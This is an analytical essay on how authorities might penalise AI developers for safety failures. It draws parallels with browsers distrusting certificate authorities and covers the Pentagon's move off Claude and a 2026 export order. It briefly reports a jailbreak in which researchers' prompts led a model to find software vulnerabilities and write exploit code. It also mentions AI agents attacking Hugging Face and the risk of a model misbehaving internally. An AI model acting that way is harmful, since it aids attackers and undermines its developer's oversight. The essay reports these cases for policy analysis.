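Experienced users faced another problem, because they had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn, who studies people's tendency to rely too much on machines, says that for a while they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

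The Pentagon still moved faster than Saunders had suggested. As of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That was a little after the 180-day limit ran out at the beginning of September. If they kept to this schedule, the Pentagon, an unusually dependent customer, left in about seven months.

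This is good evidence that even a deeply embedded developer can be replaced, but the Pentagon is an unusual customer. It has a huge budget, it can give its staff orders, and competitors were eager for its contracts. A hospital or a small software company would have less money and attract less help. Officials also had a reason to describe the move as a success, and the completion date would not show how well the replacements worked.

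Courts have since disagreed about how far the government could go. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not punish Anthropic by telling other agencies to cut their ties or by barring contractors from unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold an order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, including those that contractors run for it. The ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), relies on a 2018 procurement law that allows such an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so the Pentagon could not be sure it would work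 when needed.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Hegseth's wider ban matters most for the comparison with browsers because it would have forced every military contractor to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, much as Chrome forced websites to choose between Symantec and their visitors.

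Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could make customers delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But the company's revenue kept growing, so most private customers evidently did not leave when the government did.

### Leaving at once or in stages

Certificates have start and end dates, which made it easy to remove them in stages. AI models have no expiry date, but an authority could set one, or could ban a developer's new models while leaving the older ones on sale. Whether customers should get this extra time depends on how much harm a sudden cut-off would cause and how much the developer might do in the meantime.

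Suppose, hypothetically, that cutting a developer off immediately would cost its customers $1,000 million in lost work and rushed replacements. A planned move over 12 months would cost them $50 million, but the developer could continue to cause harm during that year. If the expected harm is $20 million a month, the planned move costs 50 + (12 × 20) = $290 million in total, far less than the immediate cut-off. If it is $100 million a month, the planned move costs 50 + (12 × 100) = $1,250 million, more than the immediate cut-off. The two options cost the same at about $79 million a month.

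This assumes that the harm stays constant until the last day. If it comes from customers' use of the model, and they leave at a steady rate, the total harm is only about half as large:

| Expected harm per month at the start | Immediate cut-off | 12-month move, constant harm | 12-month move, harm falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1,000 million | $290 million | $170 million |
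| $100 million | $1,000 million | $1,250 million | $650 million |

If the harm falls steadily, a planned move is the cheaper option for harm of up to about $158 million a month. Temporary safeguards could raise that limit further. Symantec's customers got extra time for certificates recorded in public logs. An AI developer might similarly earn a longer phase-out by accepting outside monitoring or switching off a model's most dangerous abilities.

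A developer's size may not affect whether its model should be removed suddenly or gradually. If a developer has twice as many customers, a sudden cut-off does twice as much damage, but the model probably also does about twice as much harm each month it stays available. Size favours gradual removal only if the damage from a sudden cut-off grows faster than the number of customers, for instance because competitors run out of chips to serve them. Having hundreds of millions of users is therefore not enough to show that a developer should get more time than a small one.

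The expected harm would be the hardest figure to estimate in practice. A disaster that costs $100 billion and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in any month adds $20 million a month to the expected harm. At 1 in 1,000, it adds $100 million. Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell the two apart, yet the answer may depend on which is right. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The cost of a sudden cut-off would be much easier to estimate, and customers would complain about it loudly, so officials would probably be tempted to wait too long.

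### Acting together and taking over the customers

AI regulators may have less need to coordinate than browser makers did. When the Pentagon acted alone as a customer, others could keep using Claude, but the US government's export controls in June took two models offline worldwide. The disadvantage is that nobody else had to reach the government's conclusion independently. Google's case against Symantec was more convincing because Mozilla had examined the evidence itself.

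A successor is harder to arrange for AI models than for certificates. DigiCert could replace Symantec's certificates, but a company that took over an AI developer's customers would have to either move them to a different model or keep the old one running. Moving them would bring all the difficulties that the Pentagon faced, while keeping the old model would spare the customers but leave the suspect product in use.

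The second choice might work if the fault lay in the developer's behavior rather than in the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer Claude through their cloud services. If a developer had left its filters off or hidden its test results, a cloud provider could perhaps run the existing models for a year, with the filters on, while customers looked for a replacement. Under Google's similar plan for Symantec, another CA would issue certificates that Symantec could still sell. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would not be very independent supervisors for Claude.

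### The withdrawal of June 2026

The closest thing to a real test of immediate distrust lasted 19 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. As the law firm Steptoe explains, American rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology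 as an export to that person's country, wherever the person is. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Prompts from Amazon researchers had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In June, Fortune (2026) cited media reports that Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, took the finding to the White House. So even an investor may report a developer's failings, though it is unclear whether Amazon wanted or expected a ban.

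Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the code for the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its results are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check them. If they are right, the order removed Fable but left the same ability available elsewhere. Anthropic said that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

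Customers lost both models without warning. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic's other models continued to work, and Fable was only three days old, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The order shows that a government can switch off a leading developer's best product within hours. It gives little idea of what would happen if a government removed all of a developer's models, or one that businesses had relied on for a year.

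**The terms of return.** On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more harmless programming requests, which went to an older model instead. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It also made four commitments to the government:

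- to provide early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these measures as partly a continuation of earlier work, and it is unclear which of them, if any, the government had demanded. By contrast, Mozilla's conditions for WoSign's return were on a public mailing list.

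The withdrawal did Anthropic limited financial harm. Afterwards, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares for sale by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected paperwork to cause the main delay, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could turn off its top product at short notice. Anthropic published its prospectus in October.

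The June order is a weak precedent for punishing a broken safety commitment, because nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking one. The government acted on a suspected danger. By the reasoning of the hypothetical example, cutting off Fable was worthwhile only if it could do serious harm that other models could not. On 12 June officials had little more than Anthropic's word that it couldn't, so a suspension of a few days was defensible. A 19-day suspension is harder to justify if tests on other models had shown that the danger was not specific to Fable.

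### Dependent governments and competition with China

Governments also relied on CAs that were later distrusted. The Dutch state obtained a brief exemption for its DigiNotar certificates, and Certinomis served French government websites. Military use of AI creates a stronger dependence. According to Air Force Times, the Pentagon had used Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran, and sources said it was still using Claude after blacklisting Anthropic. Although the government had presented Anthropic as a security risk, it gave the Pentagon, the department with the most sensitive work, six months to stop using Claude.

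A government in this position might avoid punishing a developer for a real safety failure, or might punish everyone's use of a model except its own. The Pentagon's move to other suppliers should make the first problem less severe, because the Pentagon can more easily do without one supplier if it keeps several. But it could still object to penalties that affected all of them at once.

Competition with China is a more common argument against restrictions on American developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limiting the release and export of the most advanced American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. After the June order, Fortune suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models from their own countries, though it noted that China has such models and Europe has no real equivalent. Foreign customers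 have a particular reason to switch, because the order was aimed at foreigners and showed companies in countries such as Brazil and India that Washington can abruptly cut off their access.

The argument works best against long restrictions on every leading American developer. It is much weaker against penalizing only one, because many of that developer's customers would move to another American company. Nineteen days without a new model is unlikely to have changed the balance between the two countries, especially if a Chinese model could already produce the result that caused the alarm. Competition also does not excuse carelessness. If an American developer cannot stop its models from attacking other companies, the United States may not gain anything by leaving that developer alone.

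### Models that customers never see

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the model. Anyone with a copy of such an "open-weight" model can run it on their own computers without asking the developer. A CA could not escape distrust in this way, because browsers check a site's certificate each time someone visits. Some software went on accepting distrusted CAs for years, but its makers could still update it, and the certificates expired. Copied weights don't expire, and the developer can't update them on other people's computers.

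An authority could make an open-weight model harder to find and use by asking websites to remove its files and cloud companies to stop offering it. It could also restrict the developer's next model. But anyone who had already downloaded the released model could keep running it, so any safeguard that depends on withdrawal comes too late. Outsiders therefore need to examine the evidence before the weights are published. This is more urgent if, as PitchBook judged, open-weight models were narrowing the gap on benchmarks. PitchBook also noted that these models lacked the business integration that keeps customers loyal to commercial developers, so banning a commercial developer would not necessarily drive its customers to models that nobody can recall.

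Distrust also does little about a model that a developer uses only inside the company. A CA has no use for a website certificate that browsers reject, but a developer can profit from a model it never sells. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that a model misbehaving internally could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or the training of later models. A ban on sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models.

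The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it stopped American employees from using the two models. To stop all internal use, an authority would need a court order against the developer or control over its computers, as well as some way of checking that the developer had obeyed.

A ban on sales might even increase internal use for a time, since the developer would have spare chips. It could also pay its staff for a long time without customers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That remainder is only about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it has committed to computing power, however, so a long ban would eventually force it to cut back its research too.

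## Which penalties would fit which failures?

Withdrawing a developer's models is the harshest penalty available, and few of the known shortfalls would justify it. A developer that forges a test result deserves a harsher punishment than one that publishes a report three weeks late, though both have broken a promise.

A proportionate penalty reflects four things: the harm the failure caused or risked, whether the developer acted deliberately, whether it had failed before, and how candid it was afterwards. Browser makers considered all four. Attackers were already using DigiNotar's false certificates, and DigiNotar had kept quiet about them. Browser makers penalised Symantec far more heavily for its second set of test certificates than for its first. They treated WoSign's false dates as more serious than its careless software because the dates looked deliberate.

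A penalty is credible if the developer expects somebody to impose it. Very harsh penalties often aren't credible, since an authority that banned a popular model over a late report would look unreasonable and probably back down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because even a good system of safeguards can only reduce risk.

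Past experience gives AI developers little reason to fear punishment. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which maps responses to real AI harms, found that punishments were limited in scope and frequency. AI companies themselves carried out most of the removals of harmful content and product recalls (97 cases). But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that, in many of the studies it reviewed, merely expecting regulation influenced how companies behaved.

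### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the best-known system of graded penalties in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) summarises the steps. A regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it tries warnings and civil fines, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected persuasion to settle most cases and very few to reach the top.

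Severe penalties make persuasion more effective, but a regulator also needs milder ones for its threats to be believable. A regulator that can only revoke licences will rarely dare to do so, and companies will notice. Nick Lamb complained of the same reluctance at Mozilla.

The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) searched more than 1,000 articles that cite the book and found 30 that directly assessed how well its ideas worked. These covered 24 separate examples, most of them some form of escalating enforcement. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, the outcome depended heavily on how officials applied it, or there was no clear difference. Half of the favourable results came without figures, so this tally of researchers' verdicts gives little indication of the size of any effect.

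The main objection, according to Baldwin and Black, is that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may be unable to start with persuasion and escalate from there. A warning letter would be an inadequate response to a model that was already helping somebody build a biological weapon. Baldwin and Black add that returning to milder measures is hard, because harsh penalties damage the relationships on which persuasion depends.

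*Responsive regulation in practice* describes how local regulators in China's Jiangsu province enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Starting strictly partly avoided the second problem. For AI, this suggests that penalties for dangerous failures should start partway up the ladder, and that the authority should write down in advance how a developer can get back to the bottom.

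### Fines on common land

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom arrived at a similar idea by studying communities that share a forest, fishery or irrigation system. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* lists eight features of communities that had long managed such resources successfully. One was graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

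*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested Ostrom's principles against later case studies. Where the studies gave enough information, graduated sanctions were present in 13 of 17 successful cases and 7 of 19 failures. The association is clear, but it doesn't prove that the sanctions caused the success. A few researchers argued that people with strong social ties don't need sanctions. In one district of Zimbabwe, for example, villagers preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

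*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) raises a stronger doubt about graduated sanctions. It examines the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some covering several centuries. Graduated sanctions were rare, with a share of 7% in the Dutch records, 1% in the Spanish and none in the English. In one example from 1621, the Dutch common of Exel fined anyone with too many sheep six stuivers for each extra animal, and double that for a second offence. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty, possibly because the commoners had made the rules themselves and felt responsible for them.

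Like the commoners, AI developers write most of their own rules, but they have less reason to obey them. Commoners who overgrazed ruined their own pasture, whereas much of the harm from a careless AI developer would fall on other people. The Dutch and Spanish records are therefore a weak argument for relying on goodwill.

Another of Ostrom's principles, that monitors should use the resource themselves or answer to its users, may matter more here. Cox and colleagues found that monitors did so in 27 of 29 successful cases but in only one of nine failures. An AI evaluator that depends on the developer for access to the developer's next model answers to the company it is supposed to evaluate.

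### AI counterparts to the certificate penalties

The table lists the browser makers' penalties roughly from mildest to harshest. Google proposed two of them for Symantec, the loss of extended validation status and shorter certificate lifetimes, but later dropped both.

| Certificate penalty | AI counterpart | Where the match fails | Has anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory logging** | Wider disclosure, such as a log entry for every serious test | Browsers can reject an unlogged certificate, but users can't tell that a test is missing | In a simulation |
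| **New audit** | A review by an evaluator the developer does not choose | There are few qualified evaluators | Yes, for audits in general |
| **Loss of extended validation status** | Loss of privileges, such as access to public contracts | Some developers have few privileges to lose | In part, as a condition for contracts |
| **Shorter certificate lifetimes** | Release approvals that expire sooner | Certificates already had end dates, but most models need no formal approval | In part, as audit findings that lapse |
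| **Date cut-off** | A bar on new releases | A developer could present a new model as an update | Yes, mostly as a voluntary delay |
| **Outside operation** | Supervised safety testing | The supervisor would still need the developer's staff and computers | No known proposal |
| **Removal** | Withdrawal of models | It doesn't reach internal use or downloaded copies | Yes, and EU law allows it |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes several of these penalties in a simulated market for AI models. Each month, a simulated regulator can ask developers for pledges, publish a warning, require safety reports, order an evaluation, impose a fine or open an emergency investigation. When this regulator follows fixed rules, it must wait three months before asking for pledges again, eight before ordering another evaluation and ten before imposing another fine. This keeps the harsher measures rare,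 as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but a real regulator with the same rule could not fine a developer that repeated its offence the next month.

Requiring an evaluator that the developer doesn't choose has the most detailed support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also lists other possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, a fund run by regulators and a levy on the industry, but recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. The immediate problem is capacity, since the paper estimates that the organisations specialising in this work have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. An authority that rejected the developer's choice might therefore have few alternatives.

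Developers have some privileges that an authority could take away. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from AI suppliers, and a developer that failed one could then lose public contracts. They also explain that a developer that signs and follows the EU's code of practice is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Without this presumption, it would have to demonstrate compliance another way. Threatening to withdraw the presumption would not affect Meta, which had not signed the code as of January 2026.

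Shorter approvals would require somebody to approve models in the first place. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a system in which developers would need a regulator's approval before deployment. Brundage and colleagues propose a looser system in which audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An authority could penalize a developer with a bad record under either system by making it renew every three months, for instance, while others renewed once a year.

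*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers what a company might do after a reviewer finds that it is breaking its own framework. It could carry on as planned, delay certain steps until it complied in key areas, or delay them until it complied in every area. Carrying on would give outsiders no extra assurance, and waiting for full compliance could hold up a release over a trivial fault. For most failures, a bar on new releases should therefore last until the company complies in key areas, though the company would be tempted to make a quick and inadequate fix. An authority could reduce that risk by deciding for itself when to lift the bar.

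No one is known to have advocated supervised testing as a penalty, but Google's plan for Symantec shows what it could look like. An outside organisation would choose the safety tests, run them and log the results, while the developer continued to build and sell its models. The supervisor would depend on the developer far more than DigiCert depended on Symantec, because DigiCert could issue certificates without help.

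Withdrawal is common in other industries. *Certified Safe* notes that American regulators can recall drugs, ground aircraft and fine companies that break the rules. According to *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025), Anderljung and colleagues proposed similar powers for AI, including penalties and licences. Withdrawal can also be partial. After regulators raised safety concerns, Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles and discontinued their "Assertive" driving mode, according to *What Comes After Harm?*. An authority could likewise order a developer to switch off one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model on sale.

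### How large must a penalty be?

A developer that thinks only about money will obey a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a safety test would earn a developer $50 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million. If the chance is 80%, the penalty need only exceed $50 million ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 million.

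An AI safety log that quadrupled the chance of detection would let an authority cut the penalty by three-quarters without losing the deterrent. The smaller penalty would also be more credible. But deterrence also depends on whether the authority acts on what it detects. If the chance of detection is 80% and the authority penalizes only half of the failures detected, the overall chance of punishment is 40% and the break-even penalty rises to $125 million.

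In practice, nobody knows these chances. Baldwin and Black describe the same difficulty in English sea fishing, where officials relied heavily on fishers to report their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and officials could not determine how many offences they had missed. An AI safety log would also consist mostly of the developer's own reports.

The American fines are small compared with current revenues. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is about $7.6 million an hour, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation about 24 minutes. Even if detection were certain, neither fine would cancel a $50 million gain from breaking the rules unless the state could prove many separate violations. The European maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion if Anthropic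 kept up that revenue for a year. A fine of that size would deter a breach that gained the company $50 million if the chance of punishment were above about 2.5%.

A penalty measured in time avoids some of these problems. If skipping a test brings a release forward by two weeks, an authority could delay the developer's next release. To deter this, the delay would have to exceed ten weeks if the chance of detection was 20%, or two and a half weeks if it was 80%. The authority would not need to estimate the gain in dollars, and the penalty would automatically cost a large developer more than a small one. The calculation assumes that a week's delay costs as much as a week's head start earns, so the delay would have to be longer if releasing first gave the developer a lasting advantage.

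### A late entry

Three invented cases show how such a ladder of penalties might work. In each, the developer has promised in its safety framework to test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to enter the result in the AI safety log within seven days. It releases a new model on 20 May.

In the first case, the developer runs the test on 10 May and the model passes, but the result does not appear in the log until 3 June, 17 days late. The log supplies most of the evidence. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording the actions of AI agents, explains two kinds of proof that logs like those in Certificate Transparency provide. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that the log has not split into conflicting versions. Such proofs are about three kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

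Neither proof can show that the test took place on 10 May. The authority needs the original computer records of the test to confirm the date, because a developer could also use a late entry to hide that it had skipped the test.

If the records are in order, the first penalty should be a public notice. The developer would have a week to reply before publication, in case the fault was in the log itself. After a third late entry within a year, the developer would have to log each test when it starts as well as when it ends. This extra duty would end automatically after six months without another late entry.

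If the model had failed the test, the case would be far more serious and a notice would not be enough, because the developer would have released the model while withholding a warning about its dangers.

### A skipped test, honestly recorded

In the second case, the developer releases the model without the test and says so in the log the same day, explaining that a competitor was about to release something similar. The developer has already admitted skipping the test, so the dispute would probably be about what the framework required. The authority would judge this by the version in force on 20 May. The developer would have 14 days to argue that its promise did not cover this kind of model, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The authority would give weight only to interpretations that the developer had published before the release.

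This case should start with stronger measures, because the danger that nobody tested for could be catastrophic. The authority would immediately order an evaluator of its choice to run the missing test at the developer's expense. Until the result arrived, the developer would have to block the model from answering advanced questions about biology. These measures are precautions, so the authority need not wait for the developer's reply before imposing them.

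The developer should also lose what it gained. If skipping the test saved two weeks, delaying its next release by slightly more than two weeks would be enough, because the developer's own entry made detection certain. If it had hidden the omission with only a 20% chance of being caught, the delay would have to be more than ten weeks. A developer that reports its own omission therefore faces a much lighter penalty, even without a special reduction for honesty.

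A second skipped test within two years, or a refusal to cooperate with the evaluator, would trigger a bar on all new releases until the developer complied in key areas. To return to the bottom of the ladder, the developer would have to publish the test result, explain who decided to skip the test and why, and complete one release with every promised test. A useful model for the explanation is what Google demanded of Symantec in 2015. Google asked for a public account of each failure and its cause, but let Symantec keep its detailed plan for fixing them confidential. An AI developer might have good reason to keep its plan confidential too, if the plan described weaknesses in its safeguards.

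### A backdated test result

In the third case, the developer first skips the test, then runs it on 1 June and enters the result on 3 June with a false date of 10 May. The log then looks identical to the one in the late-entry case.

WoSign backdated certificates, and signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) exposed some of the false dates. An AI developer that backdated a test result would be harder to catch. Suppose it logs a result on 3 June and claims to have run the test on 10 May. The log entry proves that the result existed by 3 June, but it doesn't show when the developer produced it. The authority would need evidence from outside the log, such as a cloud provider's record of when the test ran, or a reference in the results to a version of the model that did not exist on 10 May.

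Two independent records of the true date should be enough to show that the entry is false. Proving intent would take more evidence, because a template or a clerical error can produce a wrong date. Staff messages, or several wrong dates that all favoured the developer, might settle the question.

The right of reply matters most here, because a finding of fraud could ruin a company. Wilson published Mozilla's plan for WoSign as a draft and kept the discussion open. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The authority would publish its evidence, except anything that could help someone build a weapon. The developer would have 30 days to present its answer to someone who had not led the investigation. New releases would stop in the meantime.

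If the charge were upheld, the first penalty would be a year of supervised safety testing and a fine large enough to cancel the gain the developer expected. If the developer made a second false entry or lied to the investigators, it would have to withdraw every model whose tests no outsider had checked.

The terms for return should assume that other entries may be false. Mozilla made WoSign apply with new roots for that reason. Wilson allowed WoSign to sign the new roots with the old ones, but not the old roots with the new ones, because that would have extended the doubts about the old roots to the new ones. By the same logic, the developer could not use any test from the suspect period to support a new model, and would have to repeat the tests that still mattered. Markham also recommended that Mozilla keep the option to approve WoSign's security auditor, and an AI authority should insist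 on the same power.

The conditions for lifting a penalty must be possible to meet. WoSign and StartCom told Markham that they might not find a log outside Google that could handle all their certificates, and he suggested some leeway if they could show that they had tried. AI developers could have similar trouble with audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception is not yet feasible. An authority that demanded one before lifting a penalty would in effect impose a permanent ban.

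### Would the ladder punish frank developers?

A developer that records every mistake gives its critics more material than one that records few. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) warns that outside groups find it easier to spot visible, low-risk breaches than hidden, dangerous ones, and that regulators may prefer easy cases. Late entries in a developer's records would be the easiest cases. If every breach raised the penalty by one step, a frank developer could eventually be banned for paperwork breaches.

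The authority can prevent this by counting each kind of failure separately, so that late entries alone never lead to anything worse than stricter logging. Mozilla similarly sorted Symantec's failures into major, intermediate and minor ones.

A light penalty for lateness gives developers a reason to disguise worse failures as late entries. Suppose a late entry costs $1 million and a skipped test, honestly recorded, costs $20 million. A developer that skipped a test could run it afterwards, backdate the result and hope to pay only for being late. If the chance of being caught is 20%, its expected cost is 0.8 × $1 million plus 0.2 × the penalty for backdating, so honesty is cheaper only if that penalty is above $96 million. If the chance of being caught is 80%, the penalty only needs to be above $24.75 million.

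Graded penalties need not punish developers for being honest about their failures, but the penalty for falsifying a record has to be much higher than the penalty for an honest failure, especially where forgery is hard to detect. An authority could also widen the gap by lowering the penalty for honest failures, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for companies that report and correct their own violations.

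### Would developers do only the minimum?

This objection is harder to answer, because a developer can avoid most of these penalties by promising less. Brundage and colleagues observe that safety frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards, which leaves auditors with little to verify. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies the regulator with procedures and documents that hardly change the company's behavior. A log that promptly records easy tests would be an example.

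Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a partial solution called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the authority enforces them if the company does not. California's SB 53 requires developers to write their own frameworks and lets the state enforce them, but it does not require the state to approve them, so a developer can still adopt a weak one.

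Punishing a developer for running nine of ten promised tests, but not a competitor that promised five and ran all five, would teach both to promise five. The Baseline Requirements prevented this problem among certificate authorities by setting a common minimum. A similar minimum for AI would list the tests that every leading developer must run and the deadlines for logging them. It would not encourage developers to do more than the minimum, and strict enforcement of voluntary promises could even discourage them from doing so.

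One solution is to reserve heavier penalties for failures to meet the common minimum and for false records of any kind. If a developer openly missed a more ambitious promise, the authority would only publish that fact. This would weaken enforcement of voluntary promises, but developers would have less reason to stop making them.

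## Would the threat of penalties make developers disclose less?

The threat of penalties might make AI developers disclose less, because they would write most of the entries in their own safety logs. A certificate is useless until a website shows it to visitors, and anyone who sees it can add it to a Certificate Transparency (CT) log. Someone may have discovered StartCom's backdated certificate for Tyro this way. But nobody outside the company has to see a safety test, so the log looks complete if a developer skips a test and says nothing. An append-only log would also preserve a false result without revealing that it is false.

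CT also doesn't include the checks a CA made before issuing a certificate. Ryan Hurst, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, wants CAs to publish those too. A domain owner who found an unexpected certificate could then see when the request arrived, how the CA verified control of the domain and whether the check passed. A commenter replied that he had proposed almost the same thing a few years earlier and a Google employee had "shouted it down".

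An AI safety log would mostly record checks, so it would be more informative than Certificate Transparency but harder to verify. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it and may find that it answers questions that it refuses according to the log. But they can't tell whether the developer ran the promised test before release, or examine a model that the developer never releases.

### When is it worth confessing?

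*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes when a rule-breaker will report its own violation. The rule-breaker can report and pay a reduced penalty for certain, or stay silent and risk the full one. If it cares only about money, it reports when the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

In the earlier example, a developer had a 20% chance of being caught skipping a test and faced a $250 million penalty if caught. Staying silent therefore costs it $50 million on average (0.2 × $250 million), and it will confess if confessing costs less.

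Cutting the penalty by four-fifths for developers that confess hardly changes the decision to skip the test. If confessing costs $49 million, the expected penalty for skipping falls only from $50 million to $49 million, so the only developers that change their minds are those that would gain an amount between the two. In return, the authority learns of the violation and saves the cost of investigating it. A much bigger discount would seriously weaken deterrence. If confessing cost $20 million, any developer that stood to gain between $20 million and $50 million would skip the test and then confess.

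The discount for disclosure should shrink as detection becomes more likely. At an 80% chance of detection, a developer that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $200 million, so a penalty just under $200 million is low enough to encourage disclosure. By this reasoning, Symantec would have earned little leniency, because it disclosed most of its test certificates only after Google had found some that Symantec had missed.

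Kaplow and Shavell also consider rule-breakers that admit a small offence to hide a large one. Suppose total penalties are capped at $250 million, and the penalty for the worst offence is $50 million if the developer confesses. A developer that hides the worst offence by admitting only to a late log entry pays $1 million now and risks another $249 million. The chance of a check must be at least (50 − 1) ÷ 249, or 19.7%, for this to be no cheaper on average than confessing. It must be at least 20% for a developer that reports nothing, and 13% for one that admits only a $20 million offence. A developer that admits the worst offence needs no check, since it has nothing left to hide. An authority should therefore be most likely to check developers that report no offences, and almost as likely to check those that admit only trivial ones.

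In practice many rule-breakers stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that some people underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. The last possibility is the most worrying for AI. If a developer knows that its true chance of being caught is 5%, its expected penalty for staying silent is only $12.5 million, so it won't report itself in exchange for a reduced penalty of $49 million.

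The model also includes only the authority's penalty. Suppose that lost customers and lawsuits would cost the developer another $30 million whenever the failure became public. Staying silent would have an expected cost of 0.2 × ($250 million + $30 million) = $56 million. Confessing would cost $30 million plus the penalty, so the developer would confess only if the penalty were below $26 million. If publicity cost more than $62.5 million, the developer would stay silent even if the authority charged it nothing. A public log could therefore discourage confessions no matter how lenient the authority was.

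### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation authorities reduced the harm from publicity by keeping reports secret. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into the ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Before the crash, a United crew had a close call, but United's warning reached only its own pilots, according to General Aviation News (2012). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses but received none.

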